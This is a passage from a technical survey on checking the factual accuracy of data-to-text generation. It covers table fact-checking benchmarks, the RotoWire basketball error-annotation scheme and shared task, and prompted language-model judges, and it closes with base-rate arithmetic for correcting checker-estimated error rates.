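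The scores also greatly overstated the generators' accuracy. The highest NLI-Acc was 76.4% and the highest SP-Acc 45.5%, but human judges found only slightly over 20% of the best model's sentences fully correct. An entailment check that accepted every true sentence and 70% of the false ones would fit both results. It would be right on 65% of the balanced pairs and would accept 76% of a generator's output if a fifth of that output was true. Chen and colleagues still considered the checks useful for comparing generators, because the trends agreed with the human evaluation.

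### Table fact-checking in 2025 and 2026

Language models have since closed the gap to people on TabFact. *TableMind++* (2026) reports that, with a direct prompt, GPT-4.1 reached 83.9% accuracy on the full test set and GPT-5 reached 90.1%. The paper's system reached 93.7%, although its underlying model, Qwen3-8B, scored only 70.3% by itself. The researchers trained the model to write and run code. For each statement, the system drafts 16 plans, keeps the half that most resemble plans that worked before, and takes a weighted vote among their results.

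Most of the improvement seems to come from letting the model work the answer out. *Analyzing LLM Instruction Optimization for Tabular Fact Verification* (2026) compared four ways of prompting the same models on TabFact's complex statements:

| Model | Immediate answer | Step-by-step reasoning | SQL queries | Python code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 58.0% | 77.6% | 83.8% | 82.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 64.1% | 84.5% | 86.4% | 85.9% |

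When it had to answer at once, the smaller model did no better than Table-BERT had in 2019. Planning the steps first also helps. *From Table to Cell* reports that it raised a model's accuracy from 87% to between 90% and 92%, though the error margins imply a test of only about 200 statements.

Results on other tables are lower. SciTab contains claims about tables in computer science papers, with a third label for claims that the table neither supports nor refutes. The best Qwen3 result on SciTab was 69.2%, even after a program had tuned the instructions.

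*ClaimDB* (Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 language models on checking claims against whole databases, with an average of 4.6 million records per claim. As text, one database would be about 110 million tokens, far more than a language model can read, so the models had to query it in SQL. GPT-5 mini was the most accurate, at 82.7%, and 17 models scored below 55%. The commercial models were all small, cheap versions, so larger ones would probably do better. Nearly all of the best models' queries ran without errors, which suggests that the difficulty was deciding what to ask.

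A third of the claims in ClaimDB's test sets are unsupported, meaning the database can neither confirm nor refute them. GPT-5 mini recognised 78% of these and judged the rest true or false. Some open-weight models made the opposite error. Qwen3 answered "not enough information" for about half of the claims that the database could confirm or refute.

Even checkers with the best TabFact scores are likely to make mistakes on long texts. In a report with 30 derived statements, a checker that is right 94% of the time will misjudge about two.

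### Marking every error in a game report

Testing a checker on long reports requires a reliable list of the errors in them. Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, developed a procedure for making one. Three crowd workers read each basketball summary, marked every mistake, classified it and wrote a correction. The researchers then combined the three sets of marks by majority vote. To qualify, a worker had to find at least 70% of the known errors in a trial text. Annotating a summary of about 300 words took each worker 20 to 30 minutes and cost about $30 in total.

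There are six categories. Most of these examples come from a text about a game between the Memphis Grizzlies and the Phoenix Suns, which Thomson and Reiter put together as an illustration:

| Category | Example | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Number | The Grizzlies won the first half 59–42 | The score was 46–52 |
| Name | The game was on Monday | It was on Wednesday (days count as names) |
| Word | Marc Gasol led the Grizzlies with 18 points | Mike Conley scored 24 |
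| Context | "Isaiah Thomas added 15 points", right after a sentence about Gasol and the Grizzlies | Thomas scored 15, but for the Suns |
| Not checkable | Thomas is averaging 19 points so far this season | Checking it would mean looking up every earlier game |
| Other | "run with the first - round win of the season" | It makes no sense |

The workers judged accuracy about the real game, not fidelity to the data, and omissions have no category.

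The first 21 summaries, by three neural generators, had 418 errors, or about 20 each. Of these, 184 were wrong numbers, 105 wrong names and 80 wrong words. The annotators agreed well on the categories (Fleiss' kappa of 0.79). When one of them disagreed with the other two, that person usually hadn't marked the error at all.

Some errors can be marked in more than one way. Suppose a summary gives Lou Williams 30 points and 6 rebounds, which were Solomon Hill's figures. Either the name is wrong or both numbers are. The guidelines favor marking the fewest errors, which here means marking only the name. A checker that marks the two numbers has found the real problem, but its marks don't match the list.

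Thomson and Reiter used their list to test an extended version of the relation extractor that Wiseman and colleagues had introduced for RotoWire. It found 34% of the number errors and 39% of the name errors, but it can't detect the other categories. It missed a false half-time score, for example, because the data list points only by quarter and for the whole game.

### The 2021 shared task

In *Generation Challenges*, Thomson and Reiter (2021) report on a competition to find these errors more cheaply. They extended the collection to 90 summaries, gave participants 60 for training, and used the other 30, which contained 622 errors, as the test set.

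Kasner, Mille and Dušek (2021), in *Text-in-Context*, describe the best automatic entry. The National Institute of Japanese Literature used rules and a classifier, and its program was the only one that also consulted the human-written summaries. Eurecom's program turned claims into database queries, mainly for numbers. Laval University entered a program that highlights possible errors, both alone and with one person who used the highlights to mark the final errors. The table gives recall and then precision, in percent:

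| Entry | All errors | Name | Number | Word | Context | Not checkable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laval, program and person | 84 / 88 | 92 / 94 | 86 / 88 | 68 / 73 | 75 / 40 | 24 / 39 |
| Kasner and colleagues | 69 / 76 | 75 / 85 | 78 / 75 | 51 / 48 | 0 / – | 0 / – |
| Japanese Literature | 52 / 49 | 36 / 97 | 70 / 42 | 35 / 30 | 0 / – | 0 / – |
| Laval, program alone | 50 / 33 | 59 / 79 | 44 / 35 | 36 / 14 | 0 / – | 50 / 19 |
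| Eurecom | 8 / 31 | 0 / – | 21 / 33 | 1 / 10 | 0 / – | 0 / – |

No entry found any error in the "other" category. The figures for context errors are based on only eight cases, and the Laval annotator found six of them.

Wrong words were much harder to detect than wrong names and numbers, even for the person. Some words have a strict definition, such as "double-double", which means that a player has ten or more in exactly two of five statistics. The generators often used it wrongly. Other words are partly a matter of opinion, such as whether a player "led" the team. Wrong words also occur outside basketball. *Error Analysis of ToTTo Table-to-Text Neural NLG Models* reports that they were the most common type of error in the output of all seven models it examined.

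Kasner and colleagues' precision of 76% means about 139 false alarms in 30 summaries, or between four and five in each. If each summary had only one real error and the number of false alarms stayed the same, precision would fall to about 13%.

In *The Accuracy Evaluation Shared Task as a Retrospective Reproduction Study*, Thomson and Reiter (2022) looked back at the three rounds of annotation behind the collection. The average number of errors per summary was stable, at 19.6, 20.6 and 20.7, though the counts for individual error categories varied more. The same three people did all the annotation, so the study doesn't show whether other annotators would find the same errors.

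They had also left out any test game that the generators had seen in training. RotoWire has several summaries of some games, spread across its training and test sets, so a generator can memorise a human-written summary in training and repeat it in the test. Including these games would make the generator look more accurate than it is.

### Tagging each word of a summary

The entry by Kasner and colleagues labels each token in a sentence as correct or as one of the error types, in three steps:

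1. **Write out the facts.** A rule-based generator turns the game's data into sentences. Besides the facts in the table, it covers 85 kinds of derived fact, such as who won the first half and by how much, or which player scored most.
2. **Choose the relevant ones.** A version of Sentence-BERT computes a vector for every fact and for the sentence to be checked. The program keeps the 40 facts with the most similar vectors.
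3. **Tag the sentence.** A RoBERTa model reads these facts together with the sentence and labels each token.

In the paper's example, a summary credits DeMarre Carroll with "14 points, five rebounds, one assist and one steal". In fact, Carroll did not play, and Patrick Patterson had 14 points, 5 rebounds, 1 assist and no steals. The correct tags are therefore a name error on "DeMarre Carroll" and a number error on the steal.

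The first step does the arithmetic. For the Hawks and Kings, the generator would write that the Kings won the first half by 3 points (55–52), and RoBERTa would only have to detect that "the Hawks led 28–25" conflicts with this. However, someone has to anticipate each kind of derived fact. Kasner and colleagues chose theirs by reading 20 human-written summaries, and the tagger has nothing to compare with a claim outside their list.

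The training data combined the 60 annotated summaries with a larger set of synthetic errors, made by swapping names and days and changing numbers in human-written summaries. In cross-validation with the final settings, recall was 17% with synthetic errors alone and 61% with both. Training on the annotated summaries alone also did worse than the combination. Synthetic errors were useful alongside real ones but a poor substitute for them, even though swapped names and numbers resemble the generators' most common mistakes.

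The tagger processes one sentence at a time, so it can't detect that "Isaiah Thomas added 15 points" follows a sentence about the other team. It found no context errors or uncheckable statements, which were also rare in its training data.

Every automatic entry missed the same 84 of the 622 errors. Thomson and Reiter sorted them by the kind of sentence:

| Kind of sentence | Errors missed |
|---|---|
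| Simple statement, such as one player's figures under another's name | 27 |
| Comparison of the two teams | 26 |
| "The only other" player to do something | 14 |
| Facts from outside the game | 11 |
| Description of a group of players | 6 |

One comparison has the Nets "out-scoring the Kings 28-28". The only error is the verb, since both numbers are right. To check whether Ben McLemore was "the only other Net to reach double figures", a program needs the points of every player on the team and the names of those the summary has already mentioned. Thomson and Reiter expect such errors to make up a larger share of all errors as generators stop making simple ones.

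### Long inputs and unclear headings

Kasner and colleagues had to select facts because their generator produces about ten times as much text for one game as RoBERTa's 512-token limit allows. If the selection leaves out a fact needed to check a claim, the tagger can't recover it. Such omissions are especially likely for claims with "only" or "most", which depend on many facts that may not resemble the sentence.

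Table-BERT shortens its input more crudely, by keeping only the columns in which some cell matches a phrase in the statement. "The Kings led at half-time" contains a team name but no score, so this step would probably delete the score columns needed to check the statement.

Models that query the data avoid this limit, but a careless query can return hundreds of thousands of tokens. In ClaimDB, the best models typically made four to eight queries per claim, and models that made many more tended to be less accurate.

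Checking also requires knowing what the columns mean. *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (2023) reproduces a RotoWire record with field names such as "fg3a" (three-point shots attempted) and "oreb" (offensive rebounds). Turnovers are "tov" in the team's figures but "to" in a player's. The universal template from the entailment check would produce "The fg3a of Luol Deng is 2", which an NLI model is unlikely to connect with a sentence about three-pointers. Hand-written templates solve this because their author has to work out what each heading means.

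Values can be just as obscure. In one of the databases behind ClaimDB, "+" marks a molecule that causes cancer and "-" one that doesn't. Without that explanation, even a correct query would return a symbol whose meaning the model has to guess. Neither study measured how many wrong verdicts such codes cause.

### True statements from outside the data

According to *Map&Make* (2025), RotoWire's human-written game summaries often mention winning streaks, recent form and upcoming games, none of which are in the records for the game. *Revisiting Challenges in Data-to-Text Generation with Fact Grounding* (2020) argues that this content makes it harder for generators to learn to write accurately and can distort comparisons between them.

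In the shared task's training texts, wrong names were most common in the last sentence, which usually announced the next game. The generators had no data about that game, so the opponent and day they gave were usually wrong.

A checker with only the game's records can't determine which of these guesses are right. It would need more data, such as the season's schedule and earlier results. Kasner and colleagues also suggest adding data, since their facts didn't include career records or a player's points per quarter.

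An expert can sometimes use the data to infer a fact that is not listed there. *Dealing with hallucination and omission in neural Natural Language Generation* (González-Corbelle, Alonso-Moral and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of a generator of Spanish weather forecasts. Each forecast describes a table of 96 values, with separate values for the morning, afternoon and night in each of 32 zones. A simple program compared the weather terms in 272 forecasts with the tables and reported 46 hallucinations. A meteorologist considered 12 of them acceptable. One forecast mentioned hail where the table listed only showers, and the meteorologist accepted it because widespread rain can bring occasional hail.

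The program also reported omissions in 160 of the forecasts. It searched for exact terms, so it counted "high clouds" as missing from a forecast of mostly open skies that the meteorologist thought correct. Many of the real omissions were also acceptable, and in some cases the meteorologist preferred the shorter text to one that listed every value.

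## Prompted language models as fidelity checkers

The program that checked the Spanish weather forecasts could only search for exact terms. A general language model used as a checker, called a prompted judge, can instead read the table, the text and a page of instructions on what counts as an error. It needs no hand-written search patterns or templates, and no training on corrupted texts.

Some researchers ask a judge only for an overall score. Huidrom and colleagues did this, and the average of three judges matched BLEURT on their new data. For more detail, researchers commonly have the judge either mark the faulty words or answer a fixed list of yes-or-no questions.

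### Marking the faulty words

In span marking, the judge copies each faulty phrase from the text, gives a reason and picks a category. For "Blue Spice is a family-friendly pub in the city centre", a correct answer would have two entries:

| Reason | Words | Category |
|---|---|---|
| The data don't mention children | family-friendly | Not checkable |
| The data place the pub by the riverside | city centre | Contradictory |

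A program then finds the copied words in the text. "Blue Spice is in the riverside area" omits a fact but contains no wrong words, so the judge has nothing to mark.

*LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) compared six models with crowd workers on this task. Public benchmarks may have been in the models' training data, so the researchers downloaded new weather forecasts, phone specifications and football results. Four language models turned these into texts of about five sentences each, and 1,200 of the texts formed the test set. Of 230 crowd workers who took a qualifying test, 50 passed and 45 went on to annotate. For 475 of the texts, a second worker repeated the annotation to measure how well people agree.

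The table compares each judge's marks with those of the crowd workers. The F1 scores give partial credit when two marks overlap. The marks also cover misleading, incoherent and repetitive passages, so the scores don't measure fidelity alone.

| Judge | F1, any category | F1, same category | Texts with no marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.457 | 0.330 | 35.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.449 | 0.299 | 22.5% |
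| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0.462 | 0.277 | 28.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 0.392 | 0.233 | 44.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.345 | 0.206 | 4.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.377 | 0.181 | 7.4% |
| Crowd workers | – | – | 28.8% |

The scores are low, but pairs of crowd workers didn't agree well either, and the top three models mostly matched or exceeded the workers' agreement. Even the researchers averaged an F1 of only 0.44 with one another on 12 texts they all annotated.

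As the last column shows, GPT-4o marked at least one error in 95% of the texts and DeepSeek-R1 in 56%, so the estimated share of faulty texts depends on which model does the checking.

Because the crowd workers were an uncertain standard, Kasner and colleagues also checked 108 of the models' marks themselves, without seeing which model had made them. They judged 52 fully correct, compared with 49 of 108 marks by crowd workers.

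The average combines very different results from individual models. DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Of their 54 marks, 33 were correct and 2 were plainly wrong. Of the other three models' 54 marks, 19 were correct and 24 were plainly wrong. The rest were partly correct, in the wrong category or impossible to decide. The sample is small, with 18 marks per model, and the counts don't measure how many errors the models missed.

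Many of the mistakes concerned annotation conventions. The judges marked rounded numbers as misleading, treated a phone's "long-lasting usage" as a factual claim, and labeled a real contradiction as incoherent. In other cases they misread the data, for example by reporting that it contained no wind speeds when it did. Occasionally a judge marked a phrase as an error on the grounds that it agreed with the data.

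Clear guidelines prevent some of this. The full prompt told the judge to accept 11°C for 10.71°C, to ignore subjective descriptions such as "lightweight", and to skip anything it was unsure about. On 84 texts the researchers had annotated, removing these guidelines lowered Llama's F1 from 0.20 to 0.11 and raised the number of errors it marked per text from 2.4 to 3.4. DeepSeek-R1's F1 fell from 0.25 to 0.20. Other prompt changes had less predictable effects. Adding five worked examples helped Llama but hurt DeepSeek-R1. Asking Llama to reason step by step cut its F1 to 0.09, because it left out errors whenever it could produce an argument against them.

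The models were far cheaper and faster than crowd workers, who cost about $500 per 1,000 texts and took just over two minutes per text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $10.50 per 1,000 texts and took 9 seconds per text, while o3-mini cost $3.60 and took 22 seconds.

### Asking fixed questions

*An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* used yes-or-no questions. For each text, the judge answered three questions about faithfulness:

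1. Does the data support every fact in the text?
2. Are all names and values correct?
3. Are all relations correct, with none reversed or contradicted?

Each question came with an example of a violation, and the judge had to explain each answer briefly. To measure coverage, the judge also answered one question per triple, whether the text describes the information in it. Faithfulness is the share of the three questions with a "yes", and coverage is the share of triples with a "yes". A judge that made no mistakes would score the Blue Spice sentences like this:

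| Text | Facts supported? | Values right? | Relations right? | Faithfulness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Spice is a pub in the riverside area | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Blue Spice is in the riverside area | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 | 0.5 |
| Blue Spice is a pub in the city centre | No | No | Yes | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| Blue Spice is a family-friendly pub in the riverside area | No | Yes | Yes | 0.67 | 1 |

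Unlike span marking, this procedure can detect omissions, but it doesn't count errors. The wrong area fails two questions, while the invented description fails only one. A text with five invented facts would also score 0.67.

The researchers applied the questions to texts by six generators. Two were fine-tuned (T5-Large and T5-Gemma 2), and four were general models that received a prompt and three examples. The data came from WebNLG 2017, WebNLG 2020 and DART, a larger collection that includes WebNLG and E2E data as well as facts from Wikipedia tables. The judges were DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, both with reasoning turned off. The table shows T5-Large and three of the prompted models:

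| Generator | BLEU, WebNLG 2017 | BLEU, WebNLG 2020 | BLEU, DART | Faithfulness, WebNLG 2017 (DeepSeek / GLM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Large | 58.6 | 54.2 | 47.9 | 0.878 / 0.925 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 55.5 | 54.0 | 45.0 | 0.952 / 0.983 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53.7 | 54.9 | 44.0 | 0.974 / 0.988 |
| GPT-5 mini | 51.9 | 52.1 | 41.8 | 0.956 / 0.983 |

T5-Large was best or tied for best on nearly every reference-based metric on WebNLG 2017 and DART, but Gemma 4 beat it on all of these metrics on WebNLG 2020. Both judges scored all four prompted models above both fine-tuned models for faithfulness and coverage on all three datasets.

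The metrics also ranked individual texts differently from the judges. On WebNLG 2017, the reference-based metrics had rank correlations of 0.62 to 0.92 with one another, but only 0.06 to 0.36 with DeepSeek's faithfulness scores. Part of this gap probably arises because DeepSeek passed more than 90% of the prompted models' texts on all three questions. When nearly every text has the same score, no metric can correlate strongly with those scores.

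DeepSeek flagged errors more often as the input grew, from 8% of T5-Large's texts on inputs of one or two triples to 26% on inputs of four or more. For Nemotron, the rate rose from about 5% to 12%.

The researchers also tried GPTScore, which is based on the probability that a language model assigns to the text, given the data. It scored a correct sentence about the book *Above the Veil* much lower (−5.5) than a text about a Malaysian dish (−1.5), even though the second text left out a triple. The researchers drew no conclusions from GPTScore.

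### Contradictions found, elaborations missed

The researchers' annotations of 220 generated texts, 110 from T5-Large and 110 from Nemotron, also provide a test of the judges. One researcher annotated the texts, and a second reviewed every error the first had recorded and every text that a judge had flagged but the first had found no errors in.

| Error | Number | DeepSeek found | GLM found |
|---|---|---|---|
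| Contradiction or corrupted name (all by T5-Large) | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Text with an omission, T5-Large | 11 | 10 | 9 |
| Text with an omission, Nemotron | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The judges also identified the right missing triples. But 12 texts had plausible additions that the data do not state, which the researchers call unsupported elaborations, and the judges flagged only one. The first question was about this kind of error, and the prompt included an example of it, a text that calls a novel "published in English" when the data give only its country.

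The judges did catch some elaborations in the full test set, mainly where the writer made a relation more specific than it was in the data. For instance, they flagged "official language" where the predicate was *language*, and "plays for" where it was *club*.

The only faithfulness errors the annotators found in Nemotron's texts were elaborations, so the judges were nearly useless for finding the faulty texts. DeepSeek flagged six of the 110 texts and was right about one. GLM flagged two and was wrong about both. Cohen's kappa was 0.07 for DeepSeek and −0.03 for GLM, no better than chance, compared with 0.56 and 0.75 on T5-Large's texts.

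Similar overall error rates can hide disagreement about which texts contain errors. DeepSeek flagged 8.5% of Nemotron's texts in the full test set, and the annotators found an error in 8.2% of the sample, but within the sample DeepSeek and the annotators mostly flagged different texts.

The evidence has several weaknesses. With one detection in 12, the true rate could be from about 1% to 35%. The second researcher could see the judges' explanations, which may have biased the final labels towards the judges' verdicts. Errors that the annotator and both judges missed were never counted, so the detection rates are probably too high. Whether something counts as an elaboration is also partly subjective, and one person made most of those decisions.

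The judges were also small, cheap models that had to answer without reasoning. In the span-marking study, the reasoning models marked spans much more accurately, so a larger judge that reasons first might notice more elaborations. The result for these 12 texts applies only to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash.

### Two larger judges on five kinds of data

Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026), in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, used two larger reasoning models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, as judges. They needed them because they were training small generators for data without reference texts. The data covered Wikidata entities, phones, ice hockey results, weather forecasts and charts. Both judges marked spans of the generated text as incorrect, not checkable, misleading or "other".

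The table shows how closely the two judges' error counts correlated, averaged over the five kinds of data:

| Error type | Single texts | Whole systems |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect fact | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| Not checkable | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| Misleading | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| Other | 0.46 | 0.95 |
| All errors | 0.67 | 0.96 |

The models agreed well about which generators were better and fairly well about which texts contained incorrect facts, but much less about which texts had claims that the data could not confirm. In the same 48 weather reports, for example, GPT-5.1 marked 20 passages as not checkable and 7 as misleading, while Gemini marked 1 as not checkable and 57 as misleading.

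Three researchers annotated 240 texts by four systems, including those 48 weather reports. They marked an average of about 117 errors in the weather reports, compared with 204 for GPT-5.1 and 286 for Gemini. On ice hockey, the researchers marked the most errors, about 79, compared with 38 for GPT-5.1 and 56 for Gemini. An error count is therefore useful mainly for comparison with other counts from the same judge on the same kind of data.

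Song and colleagues describe GPT-5.1 as reliable for ranking systems because its error counts correlated with the researchers' at 0.73 to 0.94, depending on the kind of data. Each of the five correlations is based on only four systems, so it would have to exceed 0.95 to be significant at the 5% level, and none does. All five are positive, though, which is some evidence that the ranking is right.

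The researchers' own agreement on misleading passages was close to zero (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.03 for single texts), so the judges' disagreement on them may come from the category itself. The researchers' alpha on uncheckable claims was 0.53, so people with experience in the field can apparently agree on these to some extent.

The prompt told the judges not to count omissions, so a generator could reduce its error count by writing less. One ice hockey summary correctly gave the teams, the starting time and the final score but left out the scores for each period. Song and colleagues checked for this with a second prompt, in which the judges rated coverage from 1 to 5 and listed up to three missing points. Their best small generators covered more than untrained models of the same size, so the lower error counts did not come from leaving things out.

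A separate prompt may work better for omissions. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) had people and four models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B) mark errors in translations. Agreement on missing content was low for both people and models. The models' error marks matched people's clearly less well than people's matched one another.

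### A judge that changes the finding

*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* tested judges newer than GPT-5.1. Its main question was whether generators are less faithful when the data contradict what they learned in training. The researchers took facts about Czech and Slovak topics and made false versions by swapping in other names and values, such as dating the Battle of White Mountain to 2013 instead of 1620. Nine open-weight models turned the facts into 102,492 texts in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a language with about 25,000 speakers.

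Judges rated the faithfulness of each text from 1 to 5 and listed the incorrect claims. To choose a judge, the researchers rated 540 texts themselves and used them to refine the prompt. They then rated another 108 texts that had played no part in writing the prompt. The table shows agreement with their ratings as weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones:

| Judge | 540 texts used for the prompt | 108 held-out texts | Same score on held-out texts |
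|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, low reasoning effort | 0.78 | 0.76 | 70% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort | 0.74 | 0.74 | 69% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 71% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low effort | 0.70 | 0.75 | 71% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.56 | 0.35 | 48% |

The first four are too close to rank on 108 texts. More reasoning made little difference to GPT-5.6 Sol. The high setting used about twice as many reasoning tokens, but agreement rose only on the first sample, not the second. DeepSeek's agreement dropped sharply on new texts. The researchers had refined the prompt by running it with DeepSeek, so they probably fitted it to the quirks of the first sample.

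They considered Claude Opus 5 too expensive for all 102,492 texts, so they chose Kimi K3. Kimi's faithfulness scores were 0.05 points lower for texts from false data than for texts from true data. DeepSeek's scores for the same texts differed by 0.18 points, which anyone using only DeepSeek would have reported as a clear effect.

Even Kimi's small difference may not be real. Its ratings were 0.35 points higher than the human ratings when the data were true, but only 0.16 points higher when the data were false. That 0.19-point gap is almost four times as large as the effect Kimi was supposed to measure.

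The two judges also flagged different kinds of error. DeepSeek flagged unsupported content in 11.1% of the English texts and Kimi in 3.1%, while Kimi flagged several times as many omissions as DeepSeek. A developer deciding whether to work on additions or omissions would reach opposite conclusions depending on which judge they used.

Each text has only one human rating, and none of the raters speaks Upper Sorbian, though as speakers of Czech and Slovak they could follow much of it. The researchers chose the samples to include many poor texts, so agreement would probably be lower on ordinary output, 70% of which got the top score from both Kimi and DeepSeek.

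The results for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are encouraging, but weighted kappa combines all kinds of error, so it doesn't show whether either model would notice the elaborations that the smaller judges missed. The failures of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 are also weak evidence of how models released a year or more later would perform.

### Prompting a judge or training a classifier

Little direct evidence shows whether a prompted judge or a trained classifier is more accurate. In the *XQDT* tests, GPT-5.1 did worse than small fine-tuned verifiers on synthetic errors but nearly tied with the best one on real errors. Developers will often have to choose based on something other than accuracy.

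Training a classifier costs money, but running one is cheap enough to do on every candidate text, as in DataTuner, or at every step of generation, as in FactSpotter. A prompted judge costs little for a single study but a lot if used constantly. Song and colleagues spent about $500, mainly because some of their inputs were thousands of tokens long and each text went to two judges.

Classifier results are also easier to reproduce, because with fixed weights and settings the same data and text should get the same label every time. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* ran the same prompt twice on 540 texts, and 9% of Kimi's scores and 11% of DeepSeek's changed. The averages moved by only 0.002 and 0.015 points, so this matters less for comparing generators than for deciding whether to publish a particular text. Song and colleagues fixed the random seed and turned off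 random sampling, which helps. Some answers broke off or fell into a loop, and they kept whatever part of the error list was readable. A company can also withdraw or change a model it hosts, while a developer can keep a copy of a classifier or an open-weight judge.

Prompted judges have the clearest advantage in a new domain. A single weather input in the data used by Song and colleagues averages more than 3,000 tokens, far above RoBERTa's input limit, and the training data for a restaurant or WebNLG classifier contains no phone specifications. A judge needs only a new description of the data and the errors. This takes less work than building a training set, but someone still has to write the guidelines and label a sample of texts to test the judge on. DeepSeek's drop from 0.56 to 0.35 is a good reason to keep part of that sample away from the person who writes the prompt.

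Prompted models also give reasons for their verdicts, which DataTuner's classifier can't do. The reasons make errors quicker to check, but they are as fallible as the verdicts. Kasner and colleagues judged 53 of 108 reasons fully correct. Leaving the reasons out of the prompt hardly changed the accuracy of the marks, so they mainly help the reader.

Kasner and colleagues suggest having a model mark the likely errors and a human annotator correct the marks. This should work well for contradictions, because the annotator can quickly compare the marked phrase with the data. It is riskier for added content, because an annotator who starts from the model's marks may pay less attention to unmarked phrases.

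## Failures that better classifiers do not remove by themselves

Even a good checker raises mostly false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose a checker has a recall of 90% and a specificity of 90%, which means that it passes 90% of the correct texts. Its results on 1,000 texts depend on how many of them are faulty:

| | 5% faulty | 2% faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty texts flagged | 45 of 50 | 18 of 20 |
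| Correct texts flagged | 95 of 950 | 98 of 980 |
| Alarms that are right | 45 of 140 (32%) | 18 of 116 (16%) |
| Faulty texts among those passed | 5 of 860 (0.6%) | 2 of 884 (0.2%) |

With 2% faulty texts, 100% recall would only raise the share of correct alarms to 17%. For half the alarms to be right, the checker would have to flag fewer than 2% of the correct texts instead of 10%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives a more extreme case from content moderation. If one item in a thousand is bad, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half the alarms false.

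In *HalluPeer* (2026), a benchmark for finding false statements in peer reviews, annotators found 20 such errors in 1,161 reviews of conference papers. A Qwen3-32B model, fine-tuned only on synthetic errors, caught all 20 but had a false-alarm rate of 22.1%. It therefore raised about 250 false alarms, and only about 7% of its alarms were correct. The sources were research papers rather than structured data, but the same arithmetic applies to structured data when errors are rare.

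Such a checker can still be a useful filter. In the 2% column, it reduces the share of faulty texts from 2% to 0.2%. How useful it is depends on what happens to the 116 flagged texts. Losing 98 good texts hardly matters if a program can replace the flagged texts with template sentences, but it matters more if a person has to read them all to find 18 errors. The errors that get through will probably be mostly of the kinds the checker is bad at detecting, such as added content, rather than a random tenth of all errors.

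### Estimating how often a generator is wrong

Counting the same checker's alarms gives a poor estimate of a generator's error rate. The checker flags 14.0% of texts when 5% are faulty, 11.6% when 2% are, and 10% when none are. A generator with a 5% fault rate therefore produces two and a half times as many faulty texts as one with a 2% rate, but is flagged only about a fifth more often.

If the checker's recall and specificity are known, a formula can correct the observed rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in two steps. With θ for the true share of faulty texts, the share *p* that the checker flags consists of true alarms and false ones:

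*p* = recall × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (*p* + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

For the second generator, this is (0.116 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.80 = 0.02, the true rate. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for prompted judges, with recall and specificity estimated from a human-labelled sample.

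Those estimates have to be very precise when errors are rare. With 200 correct texts in the labelled sample, the standard error of a 90% specificity is about two points. If the sample gives 92%, the formula puts the second generator's error rate at 4.4%, more than twice the true rate, and if it gives 88%, the estimate is negative. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that a weak checker makes this worse, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero.

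Low recall causes the opposite problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge for conversational agents that caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. It reported no defects in one set of conversations, but that result is almost useless for estimating how many there were. By the paper's rough calculation, a reported rate of 10% could mean a true rate of 29% to 56%. The small judges that flagged only one of 12 unsupported elaborations in WebNLG texts have the same problem, so a low count from them is no evidence that a generator rarely writes such elaborations.

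### The correction on real data

In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) tested five checkers on 14 human-labeled datasets. Most of the sources are documents, but one dataset contains business descriptions that six language models wrote from Yelp data. For four of those models, the table shows the percentage of sentences that people and three of the checkers each labeled unsupported. Of these checkers, GPT-4 Turbo is a prompted judge, and the other two are trained classifiers from the MiniCheck family, whose developers used language models to write training examples.

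| Generator | Human labels | GPT-4 Turbo | Bespoke-7B | MiniCheck-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.7 | 3.1 | 7.0 | 24.8 |
| GPT-4 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 9.9 | 31.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 19.5 | 28.5 | 50.8 | 58.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 21.7 | 24.5 | 29.7 | 38.3 |

MiniCheck-RoBERTa's estimate of GPT-4's sentence-level error rate is about nine times too high. Longer texts give a checker more chances to raise a false alarm. At the level of whole descriptions, MiniCheck-RoBERTa flagged 46.6% of GPT-4's texts, while people found errors in 5.8%.

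The five checkers' rankings of the six generators were more reliable than their rates. Compared with human labels, each checker misjudged whether the difference between two generators was statistically significant for five or six of the 15 pairs, but none ranked a significantly worse generator significantly ahead of a better one.

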